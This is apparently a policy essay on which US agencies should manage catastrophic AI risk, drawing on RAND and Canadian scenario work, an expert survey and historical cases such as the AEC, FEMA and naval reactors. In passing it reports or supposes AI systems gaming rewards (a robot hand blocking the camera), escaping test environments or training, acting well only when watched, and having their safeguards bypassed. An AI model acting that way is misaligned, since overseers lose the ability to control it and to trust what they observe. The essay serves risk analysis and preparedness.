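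Carpenter and colleagues also consider exaggeration. They separate the writers from the underwriters so that the underwriters can read a terrifying story sceptically and give it a low probability. This separation addresses the fault that Montgomery and Nelson found in worst-case planning, but it fails if the underwriters are as frightened as the writers. An inflated estimate could then lead a regulator to delay or prohibit a useful technology, especially in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to balance it.

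The proposal is a mathematical model whose results depend on its assumptions. The version that allows for mistakes about losses assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. But underwriters who had all read the same alarming or reassuring articles might make the same mistake, and further rounds would not correct it. Insurers in the terrorism exercise mainly provide loss figures, so it is a much better precedent for estimating damage than for estimating likelihood.

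Insurers have done the harder task of estimating probabilities in other fields, because they have to set premiums. In 2009 the median premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541 a year, which Mueller and Stewart took to imply a chance of attack below one in 30,000. But the government had agreed to bear part of the largest losses, so the premium probably understated the risk. Underwriters in dark speculation might not be selling insurance, in which case they would lose no money if their estimates were wrong.

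Separating the people who write the stories from those who estimate their odds would be worth copying even without underwriters. An intelligence agency knows what enemies might attempt and could write better stories about hostile misuse than almost anyone else. But it also has programmes to fund and would be blamed for a surprise, so a different body should estimate the odds. For loss of control, engineers who have investigated real incidents should write many of the stories, but neither they nor their employers should estimate the odds.

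## What security planners have done about AI catastrophes so far

In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which told the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess events that could set back or end human civilisation. FEMA is the part of the Department of Homeland Security that deals with disasters. The assessment covered AI, so a security department owned part of the problem more than three years before the dispute of spring 2026.

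### The task that Congress set

The Act gives pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and sudden climate change as examples, along with "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies (U.S. Code, *Title 6—Domestic Security*). It does not mention AI by name, but that wording is broad enough to cover both misuse of AI and loss of control over it.

The law requires the department to coordinate with sixteen sets of officials, from the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the Environmental Protection Agency. The list includes the under secretary of commerce responsible for NIST but not the Director of National Intelligence, though the department may add other people. Congress had earlier considered having the President set up a committee on catastrophic risk with the intelligence director as a member.

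Congress required the department's report to include experts' estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. The report also had to forecast, in words and in numbers, whether the risk would change much within ten years. For individual threats, the law required estimates only "where reasonably feasible and credible". The first report was due by 23 December 2023, and later ones are due every ten years. That interval is reasonable for supervolcanoes, but a report on AI could be out of date long before the next one is due.

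The Act requires Homeland Security to estimate the threat, but the only new authority it gives the Secretary is to coordinate the assessments and reports. The Act does not let the department test a model or demand information from the company that built it.

### An assessment without odds for AI

The department's science directorate and FEMA passed the work to a research centre that RAND runs for the department. The centre's report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), examines AI alongside the five other threats. It gives fairly firm odds for the natural ones. A volcanic eruption of the largest kind occurs about once every 15,000 years, and an asteroid three kilometres wide hits the Earth about once every 10 million years. The published estimates it cites for nuclear war this century range from negligible to over 80 percent. It calls the likelihood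 of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain and offers no figure of its own.

Willis and colleagues did not build the assessment around probabilities because AI has no record of past catastrophes, and they thought even a structured survey of experts would probably fall short for such a new risk. They also thought that ranking all six threats by probability would hide how different the threats are, since a volcanic eruption, for example, does not depend on human decisions.

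Instead, they asked how each threat could come about, what harm it would do, what people could do about it, and how good the evidence was. They counted deaths, but also damage to ecosystems, economies, governments, and people's ability to lead a decent life. An event that killed relatively few people but stopped governments from working could therefore count as a catastrophe. This method helps planners see where they could interrupt a chain of events. It is less useful for deciding how much to spend, and the assessment mainly gives the direction of overall risk, which has been rising and will probably keep rising for the next decade.

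### RAND's conclusions about AI

Willis and colleagues treat AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, "like pouring gas on a fire". It could help a terrorist design a pathogen, or a faulty warning system could lead a president to believe that enemy missiles were on the way. They also explain how an AI system can pursue the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a robot hand when a human observer thought it had grasped a ball. The hand learned to position itself between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp and earned the reward.

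They found too little evidence to suggest that AI would add a global catastrophe to existing dangers within 30 years. They also saw "no compelling evidence" that AI could take control from humanity in that time, and described accounts of how this might cause a catastrophe as thought exercises. Yet they cited a 2022 survey in which 559 machine-learning researchers gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. In another study they cited, 80 participants, 32 with AI expertise, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5 percent.

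The assessment sometimes treats deep uncertainty and a lack of evidence as reasons to expect safety, which they are not. But a government assessment has to rely on documented evidence, and there was little of it in 2024. The incidents in which frontier models attacked real organisations came two years later.

The assessment's treatment of preparedness is harder to defend. It sorts measures against each threat into four groups: making the event less likely, interrupting it, reducing the harm, and improving response and recovery. For AI, it suggests building safer systems, pausing development until safety procedures exist, keeping humans in charge of high-risk decisions, and being able to undo a bad deployment. It lists nothing for reducing the harm and calls response and recovery "not applicable" because the routes to disaster are so uncertain. Yet for supervolcanoes it includes untested ideas,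 such as giant tents in the stratosphere to catch erupted material.

Planners can see that hospitals would need generators if an AI system shut down the power grid, even if they don't know how it might do so. Willis and colleagues make a similar point when they say that civil defence and stronger government could help against many of the six threats, and possibly all of them. They also recommend testing combinations of measures against a wide range of scenarios and adjusting them as new information arrives, though they left that testing to others because their task was assessment. But they also advise governments to develop plans when "adequate evidence" supports the assessment of a risk, and an official could easily read this as permission to wait on AI.

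RAND has since worked on emergency preparedness for loss of control, and in October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for responding to incidents with AI agents. It was still uncertain how a disaster might happen, but the agencies could at least tell companies to prepare to contain a system and notify the government.

### A follow-up without a deadline

The public learned of the assessment on 31 October 2024, ten months after the legal deadline, from RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024). The department may have given Congress a copy sooner.

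The Act also requires a strategy for looking after civilians in a catastrophe. Under the U.S. Code, Homeland Security must add this strategy as an annex to each plan that coordinates federal agencies in an emergency. One of these plans is FEMA's *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023), published three months after the Act became law.

The annex must assume that several kinds of infrastructure are down, which could include electricity, water, transport, communications and health care. It must also assume that state and local governments are largely out of action and that the armed forces are fighting elsewhere or otherwise unable to help much. The strategy has to explain how the government would meet people's basic needs, what it would ask of allies and how households could prepare. None of this depends on what caused the disaster, so the same strategy could be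 used after a cyberattack by a hostile state or by an AI system that nobody controls. Congress had thus ordered the kind of response planning that Willis and colleagues later thought did not apply to AI.

The law's weakness is that it sets no deadline for the annex. FEMA must hold a national exercise within a year of adding the annex, and the department must report to Congress within a year of the exercise, so neither deadline takes effect if the department never finishes the annex. It is unclear whether FEMA has completed the annex or held the exercise.

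In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of national response policy within 240 days. According to NHMA's *Agency and White House Updates*, a bulletin for people who work on natural hazards, the order calls for a National Risk Register and a move away from the "all-hazards" approach, in which planners build capacities that are useful in any emergency. A register could give AI catastrophe a formal entry and perhaps a named owner, as Britain's does for many risks. But if officials plan only for listed hazards, they will be less ready for an AI disaster that isn't on the list.

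RAND continued related research in 2025. *Henry H. Willis — Publications* lists a study of how American adults see the six threats and another of how mature risk analysis is at the Department of Homeland Security. The second subject mattered because the National Research Council had criticized the department's methods in 2010.

### What "assume the worst" means

RAND's later work on AI deals less with natural hazards and more with competition between states. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (February 2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd write that AGI might produce a decisive weapon, shift power between countries more gradually, enable non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, act as an independent agent, or make the world less stable as countries compete for it. The list is useful for checking any strategy, because a measure that eases one problem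 can worsen another. For instance, a country that raced to develop a decisive weapon first might frighten its rivals into attacking.

*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) recommends planning in advance for the most difficult events AI might produce, without claiming that they will happen. This position is more moderate than the one percent doctrine, which the title resembles. The essay cites the attacks of September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Officials could see many of the forces that led to these events, but they failed to plan for the most difficult events those forces might produce and had to improvise.

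Chorev and Predd want American leaders to be ready to change strategy this decade, and perhaps during the current presidential term, whatever those leaders think of AI's prospects. They ask officials to work through the trade-offs they may face and find practical steps that both reduce risk and strengthen American competitiveness. They warn that some measures that look unnecessary now will later seem obvious.

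Preparing options requires much less of a government than acting as if the worst had already happened. A government can draft emergency powers without using them, or decide in advance who would call the Chinese leadership. However, a plan meant to serve both safety and competitiveness needs a rule for which comes first when they conflict. If an American company had a dangerous model and a Chinese company was a month behind, a pause would serve safety but hurt competitiveness.

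RAND has also run crisis exercises on advanced AI, which offer a way to rehearse such decisions.

### Accidents short of catastrophe

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026), published by RAND in July, comes closer to testing a strategy. Brian Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other. Companies are adding AI agents to such systems, so Jackson expects "normal AI accidents." He cites a survey in which only one in five companies already using AI said it had mature arrangements for governing autonomous agents.

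Jackson judges a country's success by the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. In an invented example, two countries each gain 100 units a year from advanced AI. The leader starts two years earlier but loses 40 units a year to accidents, while the follower loses 20. The leader's net gain is 60 a year and the follower's is 80, so the follower catches up eight years after the leader began, when each has accumulated 480 units. A country that comes second in developing AI could therefore still do better in the end.

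He compares four hypothetical futures that all bring large benefits but different amounts of damage. Resilience protects profits in the milder futures and may determine whether companies or governments survive in the harsher ones. He suggests borrowing from civil defence and from the preparations made against terrorism after 2001, with households, companies and local governments working alongside the federal government.

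This is a good argument for resilience as a hedge, and it could persuade officials who care more about competition than safety. But Jackson deliberately sets his futures between great abundance and cataclysm. The individual accidents he considers might cost billions of dollars, yet they fall well short of a national or global catastrophe. His comparison therefore shows that resilience is worth having if AI causes many moderate disasters, but not how well the same measures would work against a single event that killed millions.

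RAND researchers have also tried to find out which precautions would reduce the chance of catastrophe. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 American experts. In this method, participants typically answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing what others said. The question is well chosen, but the answers are opinions, not tests of the precautions.

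### Five futures in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reported on the workshop in 2026.

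The organisers built their scenarios, all set in 2030, from three uncertainties: how quickly AI improves, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers are close to the lead. They chose scenarios that would reveal neglected dangers, regardless of how likely the scenarios were.

| Scenario | State of AI | Main security risk | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stall | Little more capable than in 2025, but easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
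| Precarious precipice | Advanced but short of AGI; mostly controllable | Humans gradually lose their role in decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | War driven by competing AI systems | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate internationally so that it serves humanity |
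| Rogue superintelligence | One or more that nobody can control | Human extinction | Cooperate internationally to stop anyone from building one |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota's strongest recommendation is that no country or company should develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. Scientists would define the capability level above which developers need authorisation, and citizens would have a say in how much risk to accept. They also recommend limits on AI in important military decisions, and checks to prevent a chief executive or political leader from using advanced AI to seize power. American proposals for security agencies seldom discuss such a seizure of power, perhaps because it could come from within the government.

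The workshop gave Canadian officials a much wider set of dangers to consider than cyberattacks. But it matched each response to a scenario, and a government does not know in advance which one it faces. Some responses also conflict. If AI stalls, the advice is to speed up adoption, but in the "precarious precipice" scenario too much adoption is part of the danger. A planner using robust decision making would test one policy, such as subsidising AI in hospitals and power companies, against all five scenarios. Better cyber defences would probably do well, since they would do some good in most of the scenarios and little harm in any.

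Cass-Beggs and da Mota call their findings preliminary and say scenarios will be important for testing whether policies are robust. Their participants did not necessarily endorse the recommendations. The workshop is therefore better evidence of what informed people thought worth discussing than of Canadian policy.

### What practitioners told the 2026 survey

The Institute for Security and Technology's survey of 111 American practitioners, conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute, collected opinions rather than plans. It asked 70 questions in five sections, on subjects including the armed forces, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. Respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals or admirals. The median respondent's best guess for the arrival of AGI was 2032.

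Of the 56 people who gave both figures, 61 percent put the risk of catastrophe at or above the limit they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. That is only about 34 people, fewer than a third of the whole sample, but the result is notable because they have spent their careers trying to keep the United States ahead.

Forty percent of respondents saw at least a five percent chance that AI would kill 10 million people or more by 2050. By the earlier break-even table, a five percent chance would be just enough to justify a measure that cost $100 billion a year and halved the risk. These respondents could therefore support very expensive precautions on ordinary cost-benefit grounds if they believed the precautions would work.

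The 33 percent in the institute's announcement is the respondents' median estimate of the probability that AI would escape human control within ten years, though the announcement could give the impression that a third of them predicted it.

Specialists also answered questions about their own fields. Of the 42 people who completed the cybersecurity part, 57 percent expected attackers to gain the advantage in the near term, and 93 percent favoured mandatory rules on cyber risks from AI. Among 25 experts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 70 percent expected AI to meaningfully increase the risk of biological weapons within three years. In groups this small, a few people's answers can change a result by ten points or more, but the support for mandatory cyber rules is too strong to be due to chance.

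Although 87 percent of respondents thought AI could work out sensitive information from public or commercial data, only 6 percent ranked this among the top three threats to national security. Respondents may not have connected AI's capabilities with the threats they pose, and the institute suggests that a lack of technical expertise may be partly responsible. A simpler explanation is that respondents could choose only three threats and considered biological weapons a higher priority.

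Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led the study, said she was sure the summer's incidents would have affected the results if the survey had still been open. The survey is therefore most useful as a baseline. If the institute asked the same people the same questions now, it could measure how much real cases of lost control change expert opinion.

### Warning signs, plans and money

Scenarios can affect policy when officials agree on which warning signs to watch for and who will act on them. Tkeshelashvili ended by asking which capabilities society should treat as warning signs, and the CIGI report left the same question to scientists. Officials could start with research from Tkeshelashvili's institute on signs that people are losing control of an AI system, but they would still have to choose which signs to use and decide how to respond to each. For example, if an agent broke out of its test environment,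 its developer might have to stop similar tests until an agency had seen the records.

Testing an existing policy against CIGI's five futures would not be difficult either. The voluntary framework in the June 2026 executive order, for example, would do fairly well if AI stalls, because the main danger then is misuse for cyberattacks, which the NSA's benchmark measures. It would do little in the hypercompetition scenario, where one of the superintelligences may belong to a foreign state that will not offer it for testing. It could fail completely against a rogue system, which might escape during training, before its developer had offered it to anyone. Officials could reduce this last weakness by asking for reports on incidents during training, as they began to do in October.

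Of the work described here, Jackson's paper comes closest to such a comparison, but it leaves out catastrophes. Willis and colleagues recommend stress tests, and the CIGI report expresses hope for more detailed planning. RAND remains interested in the subject. *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology*, from RAND, features a September 2026 paper on American strategy for superintelligence in an uncertain future. But none of these studies can be clearly linked to a budget or operational plan. The administration's most visible decisions of 2026 followed real events: the release of Mythos, the discovery that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and the attack on Hugging Face.

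The studies may still have helped officials respond more quickly when those events came. Security agencies also keep many of their plans secret, and the NSA or the Pentagon may have secretly tested responses to an escaped AI system, so the public record is not enough to conclude that they are unprepared. Think tanks did most of the published work, some of it under government contract, and much of it could have been done just as well for a civilian agency.

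## What other rare catastrophes show about who should be in charge

No agency has managed an AI catastrophe, so people debating who should own the risk look to other fields. The most useful cases have enough evidence to determine who was in charge, what they had prepared, what worked or failed, and whether the agency's place in government explains the result. The last is the hardest to determine because agencies also differ in funding, leadership and luck.

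### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a government monopoly on atomic technology, mainly for weapons. In 1954, Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the AEC to encourage the new industry and protect the public from its hazards, while continuing to make weapons. In their official history, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude that these functions "proved to be incompatible" within one agency.

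Trouble began within two years. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure it could run there safely. While the staff were still reviewing the application, Chairman Lewis Strauss told Congress he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. In August the commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the utilities resolve the safety questions before operating the reactor. Harold Vance, who voted for the permit, said the commission would not ordinarily issue one in such circumstances but that waiting "might delay a very important program". The AEC refused to show the advisers' report to the governor of Michigan. Ten years later a loose piece of metal blocked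 the flow of coolant and some of the reactor's fuel melted, though no member of the public was harmed.

Congress responded in 1957 by making the advisers' committee permanent and requiring it to publish its reports on licences. The same law gave reactor owners $500 million of government accident insurance on top of the $60 million that private insurers would offer. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a government laboratory estimated that year that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and destroy $7 billion of property, far more than the insurance would cover. The AEC relied on a poll of experts to judge how likely such an accident was, much as people now do with AI.

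By the late 1960s the AEC knew that a melting core might break through the building meant to contain it, which made emergency cooling systems essential. Engineers had little evidence that these systems would work, but the AEC moved money from this research to its breeder reactor programme. In tests in 1970 and 1971, researchers drained the water through a break in a model reactor with a nine-inch core, then injected emergency coolant. About 90 percent of the coolant ran out through the same break without reaching the core. The model was a poor imitation of a real reactor, whose core was 144 inches long, but Walker and Wellock report that the AEC tried to hide the results even from the congressional committee that supervised it. The AEC was under pressure to license plants faster and did not want a public argument about safety.

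The AEC's budgets show the same priorities. In its report *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations called the AEC's regulatory division "weak and undernourished". Regulation received 3.8 percent of the AEC's spending on developing and regulating civilian reactors in 1969 and 14 percent in 1974.

On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that split the Atomic Energy Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety the following January, while weapons and the promotion of nuclear power went to a research agency that became part of the Energy Department in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). According to the NRC, supporters of nuclear power wanted the split as well as people worried about safety, and President Nixon had asked for a separate agency partly because he hoped it would license plants faster.

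An independent regulator did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, when a stuck valve and a series of operators' mistakes caused about half of a reactor's core to melt. The containment held and very little radiation escaped. Splitting the AEC had removed a reason to suppress warnings, but the NRC still failed to recognise them. Like the AEC, it had assumed that the main danger was a break in a large pipe. Similar malfunctions had already happened at other plants, and nobody had put the reports together. After the accident, the NRC set up an office to study operating data from every plant, which is the kind of learning Ortega wants from his incident regime for AI.

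The AEC case counts only partly against security agencies. The AEC was legally a civilian body, and its duty to promote the nuclear industry most clearly distorted its safety decisions. But fear of the Soviet Union was a major reason for promoting that industry. One commissioner warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" that Moscow might win. The lesson therefore applies to any agency that would test AI models while wanting American AI to advance quickly, which could include the Commerce Department as well as the Pentagon.

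The Senate committee also found a failure that supports the case for putting security agencies in charge. An internal AEC study had judged the protection of bomb-grade material in private hands "entirely inadequate" to stop thieves from making a weapon. One reason was that the regulatory division gave theft less attention than reactor safety. The AEC accepted that 44 pounds of plutonium might be enough for skilled terrorists to make a weapon. The committee responded by giving protection against theft its own bureau inside the new regulator, equal in rank to the reactor safety bureau.

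### FEMA and Hurricane Katrina

The Department of Homeland Security had the opposite problem after it absorbed FEMA, until then an independent disaster agency, in March 2003. The department's main purpose was to prevent another attack like those of September 2001, and emergency managers soon complained that it was stripping FEMA of money and authority.

The department gave state and local governments $11.3 billion for emergency preparedness over four years, according to *Homeland Security* (2005) by GAO, Congress's auditor. It directed most of its grants for police, firefighters and other first responders towards terrorism. Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) reported that GAO did not think the department could properly assess what the money had achieved.

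This spending could also help with natural disasters, because GAO also found that they require similar abilities to terrorist attacks for response and recovery. For example, a radio network bought in case of a bombing also works in a flood. The needs differ most in prevention, because agencies can stop some attacks before they happen but can't stop a hurricane.

Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, less than three weeks after the auditors released their report. More than 1,500 people died, and tens of thousands went without basic necessities for almost a week, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006). In July 2004, FEMA had already paid for an exercise, called Hurricane Pam, in which a strong storm flooded New Orleans, but the planners then had trouble finding money to finish the work.

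Investigators disagreed about the cause. The inspector general thought the department's focus on terrorism had left it unable to deal with the hurricane's aftermath (WUNC, *Report Slams Homeland Response to Katrina*, 2006). The Senate inquiry blamed years of poor leadership and inadequate funding, and concluded that FEMA was beyond repair (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Senate Panel Advises Scrapping, Then Rebuilding, FEMA*, 2006). Yet the senators wanted to put FEMA's replacement inside the same department (Domestic Preparedness, *Hurricane Katrina*).

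These explanations overlap, since a department focused mainly on terrorism may neglect to fund anything else. Michael Brown, FEMA's director during the storm, said he had told President Bush after the 2004 Asian tsunami that the agency lacked the resources for a catastrophe on that scale. He also said he had told White House officials several times that FEMA was not getting the money and staff it needed. His account appears in additional views that members of the Senate committee attached to *Hurricane Katrina*. Brown had lost his job over the response and had a strong motive to blame others, but emergency managers had been making the same complaint since 2003.

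FEMA's earlier history suggests that its place in government was only part of the problem. It was an independent agency in 1992, when it responded so slowly to Hurricane Andrew in Florida that some members of Congress wanted to abolish it. President Clinton then appointed James Lee Witt, an experienced state emergency manager, to run it, and FEMA improved greatly while remaining independent. The Coast Guard is an even better comparison because it joined Homeland Security on the same day as FEMA, yet it rescued or evacuated more than 33,000 people after Katrina and received wide praise. The law that created the department required it to keep the Coast Guard intact, and Coast Guard commanders could send helicopters without waiting for orders from Washington.

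Congress gave FEMA similar protection in October 2006. The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act left the agency in Homeland Security but restored its responsibility for preparedness and limited the Secretary's power to take away its functions. It required FEMA's head to have emergency management experience and made that person the President's principal adviser on the subject. FEMA did much better after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, then struggled badly in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in 2017. Legal protection may have helped, but FEMA still didn't have enough trained staff for several disasters in one season.

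### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1972, the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its programme to make them. Military laboratories did part of the work, and a network of institutes posing as a civilian drug organisation did much of the rest.

RAND's Jason Matheny told Schneider and Hauser that some of the worst pathogens in the Soviet weapons program came from laboratories trying to grow, not from strategic analysis. Growth brought prestige, promotions and secure jobs. To attract the best biologists, a laboratory needed interesting problems, such as modifying a pox virus. By his account, the Soviet Union ended up with an arsenal that made no strategic sense. Its scientists were even developing a smallpox virus that could resist vaccines and antiviral drugs, which might have killed a great many Soviet citizens.

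Leaks were also a danger. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The outbreak ended because anthrax rarely passes from person to person. Matheny calls it a close call because the same programme was working on smallpox, which does spread between people.

He gave this explanation briefly in an interview, without documents to support it, and the programme kept most of its records secret. His interviewer suggested another motive, which was that Soviet leaders believed the United States wanted to destroy their country, a belief that could justify almost any weapon. The two explanations fit together, since a laboratory director who wants a bigger budget can get one more easily from a frightened government.

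Staff at American military laboratories presumably had careers and budgets to protect too, but President Nixon ended the country's offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. Scientists outside the government, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, had been able to argue against it. Soviet biologists had no such chance, and after 1972 their government could not admit that its own programme existed. So the failure had more to do with secret laboratories that nobody outside could question than with military ownership alone.

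For AI, this case is most relevant to Zelikow and colleagues' proposal to build models designed to do terrible harm so that defenders can study them. The engineers might start competing to build the most harmful one. A government that started such a programme would need someone outside the programme with the power to cancel projects and nothing to gain from their success.

### The Navy's reactors

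The US Navy's safety record with nuclear reactors is the best argument for letting a military organisation manage a dangerous technology. Its first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in 1955. Since then the Navy has counted more than 7,000 combined years of reactor operation without a reactor accident.

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who founded the naval reactor programme, controlled almost everything about it. He interviewed the officers who would run the reactors, insisted on long training, and made his engineers responsible for each reactor from design to disposal. He held posts in both the Navy and the AEC, so he could act as customer and supplier. Today's director still works for both the Navy and the Energy Department, and serves for eight years, long enough to outlast admirals or politicians who want quick results. The NRC does not license naval reactors. The office that develops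 them also judges their safety, the same combination that failed in the AEC's civilian programme.

The combination may have worked because the Navy would have suffered the consequences of its mistakes. Its sailors live close to the reactor, and a bad accident in a foreign port might have closed every friendly harbour to nuclear ships. By contrast, an AI developer's staff are in no more danger from a released model than anyone else.

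Military ownership cannot be the main reason for the American Navy's success, because other military reactors did much worse. In January 1961 a small reactor that the US Army was developing in Idaho exploded after an operator pulled a control rod too far out, killing all three men on duty. The same year a coolant leak on the Soviet submarine *K-19* exposed its crew to radiation, and eight of them died within weeks. In 1985 ten people died when a Soviet submarine's reactor exploded during refuelling.

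Naval reactors may well be safer than civilian ones under the NRC, but the lack of accidents on both sides cannot prove it. If an event has not happened in N independent trials, statisticians can be about 95 percent confident that its chance per trial is below 3/N. For the Navy's 7,000 reactor-years, that limit is about one in 2,300 a year. American commercial reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core melting, which gives a limit of about one in 1,300. Because these are upper limits, the true rates could be equal, or the civilian rate could be lower. The two groups are also hard to compare because naval reactors are smaller and usually run well below full power.

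### Securing Soviet weapons

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, thousands of its nuclear weapons were in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, guarded by soldiers whose pay was late or worthless. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million of its existing budget to help secure and dismantle them. Over the next two decades the programme helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroyed hundreds of missiles. By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had no nuclear weapons.

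The Pentagon's place in government probably helped. The money came from a very large budget and counted as defence spending, which made it easier to justify to legislators who disliked foreign aid. Russian officers were also more likely to open a missile base to other officers than to a civilian aid agency.

Civilian specialists still did some of the most delicate work. In 1994 a team largely from the Energy Department's Oak Ridge site in Tennessee spent weeks in Kazakhstan packing about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Air Force planes flew it to Delaware, and it went by road to Oak Ridge. The Energy Department ran a separate programme to protect nuclear material at Russian sites, and the State Department helped to find peaceful work for weapons scientists.

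The Pentagon also made expensive mistakes. It paid almost $100 million for a plant to dispose of Russian rocket fuel, then learned that Russia had used the fuel to launch satellites. The programme depended on Moscow's consent, which ended in stages after 2012.

Nobody can say how many thefts the programme prevented, but officials could count the warheads and missiles that were gone. This makes it a reasonable example to follow in guarding a few data centres that hold powerful AI models. It is much less useful once someone has stolen a model because, unlike a missile, a stolen model can be copied onto as many computers as can hold it.

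### Asteroids

NASA leads American defence against asteroids. Its researchers publish the chance that each known object will hit the Earth and update the figures as new observations arrive. Astronomers and space agencies have also agreed in advance when to act. An international warning network issues a notice if an object more than about 10 metres wide has more than a one percent chance of impact. Space agencies begin to consider a mission if an object more than about 50 metres wide has more than a one percent chance of hitting within 50 years.

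Asteroid 2024 YR4 tested these rules in early 2025. A telescope in Chile found it in late December 2024, and astronomers thought it was between 40 and 90 metres wide, big enough to devastate a city. In late January its chance of hitting Earth in December 2032 passed one percent, and the network issued its notice within days. NASA's estimate reached 3.1 percent on 18 February and was close to zero a week later.

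The increase did not mean anyone had made a mistake. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a line 100 Earth-widths long, with every point equally likely, and that the Earth lies on that line. The chance of impact is one percent. If better observations shorten the line to 33 Earth-widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about three percent. Once further observations shorten the line so that it no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to zero. NASA and the European Space Agency explained this while the number was still rising, so the public could follow the story without assuming that officials were hiding something.

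Security agencies have supporting roles in asteroid defense. Military satellites detect fireballs in the atmosphere, the Space Force shares the data, and FEMA rehearses the response on the ground. In a 2022 test, NASA itself shifted an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it.

Civilian leadership did not guarantee enough money. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of nearby asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, and well after that deadline NASA had found fewer than half. NASA's success with asteroids also would not carry over easily to AI. Astronomers understand asteroid motion extremely well, so another week of observation nearly always improves their estimate of an asteroid's path. More observation of an AI system may only show that it behaves well when someone is watching. AI officials could still copy the agreed thresholds used for asteroids by deciding before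 an incident which test result requires a public warning and who will issue it.

### Pandemics

Responsibility for pandemics has moved often within the US government. The national stockpile of emergency medicines began under the health department in 1999, passed to Homeland Security in 2003, and returned the next year. President Obama created a pandemic office in the National Security Council after the Ebola outbreak of 2014, and the Trump administration merged it into another office in 2018. In 2022 Congress established a new White House pandemic office, which reportedly had almost no staff by mid-2025.

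In 2019 the health department ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, which simulated a flu pandemic that killed more than half a million Americans. Participants were unsure whether the health department or FEMA was in charge. The government still had not resolved the confusion when COVID-19 arrived, and in March 2020 the lead passed from the health department to FEMA mid-emergency.

The health department had a similar bias to Homeland Security's. For much of the decade before COVID, officials spent close to half of the stockpile's annual budget on anthrax vaccines but did not replace most of the masks they had handed out during the 2009 flu pandemic. Anthrax is mainly a terrorist threat, so fear of a deliberate attack had displaced preparation for a natural outbreak even though a civilian agency was in charge. Moving a risk to a civilian agency does not remove that fear, because Congress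 and the White House still decide much of what the agency buys.

The government's greatest success against the disease, Operation Warp Speed, combined civilian and military agencies. The health department worked with vaccine companies, an Army general managed logistics, and the Defense Department handled much of the contracting. The civilian Food and Drug Administration still decided whether each vaccine was safe and effective enough to use. Americans began receiving vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

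Even COVID did not lead to lasting investment in pandemic preparedness. Matheny told Schneider and Hauser in 2023 that it had killed more than a million Americans and done over $10 trillion of damage, though it killed fewer than 1% of the people it infected. He said the country still had not made the investments that would meaningfully reduce the chance of another pandemic, and that the policy community was tired of the subject. If the country did not invest enough in preparedness after a million deaths, an AI agency should not count on getting a budget for it after a near miss.

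### What so few cases can show

The table compares each case with three features of AI: private companies develop it, it changes within months, and human adversaries may exploit it.

| Case | Who was in charge | How far the agency's place in government explains the result | Features of AI that the case lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian reactors before 1975 | AEC | A great deal, because the same commissioners promoted and licensed reactors | Change within months; adversaries, apart from thieves |
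| Hurricane Katrina | FEMA, in Homeland Security | Partly, along with leadership and money | All three |
| Soviet biological weapons | Military and secret state laboratories | Partly, because no outsider could stop the work | Private developers |
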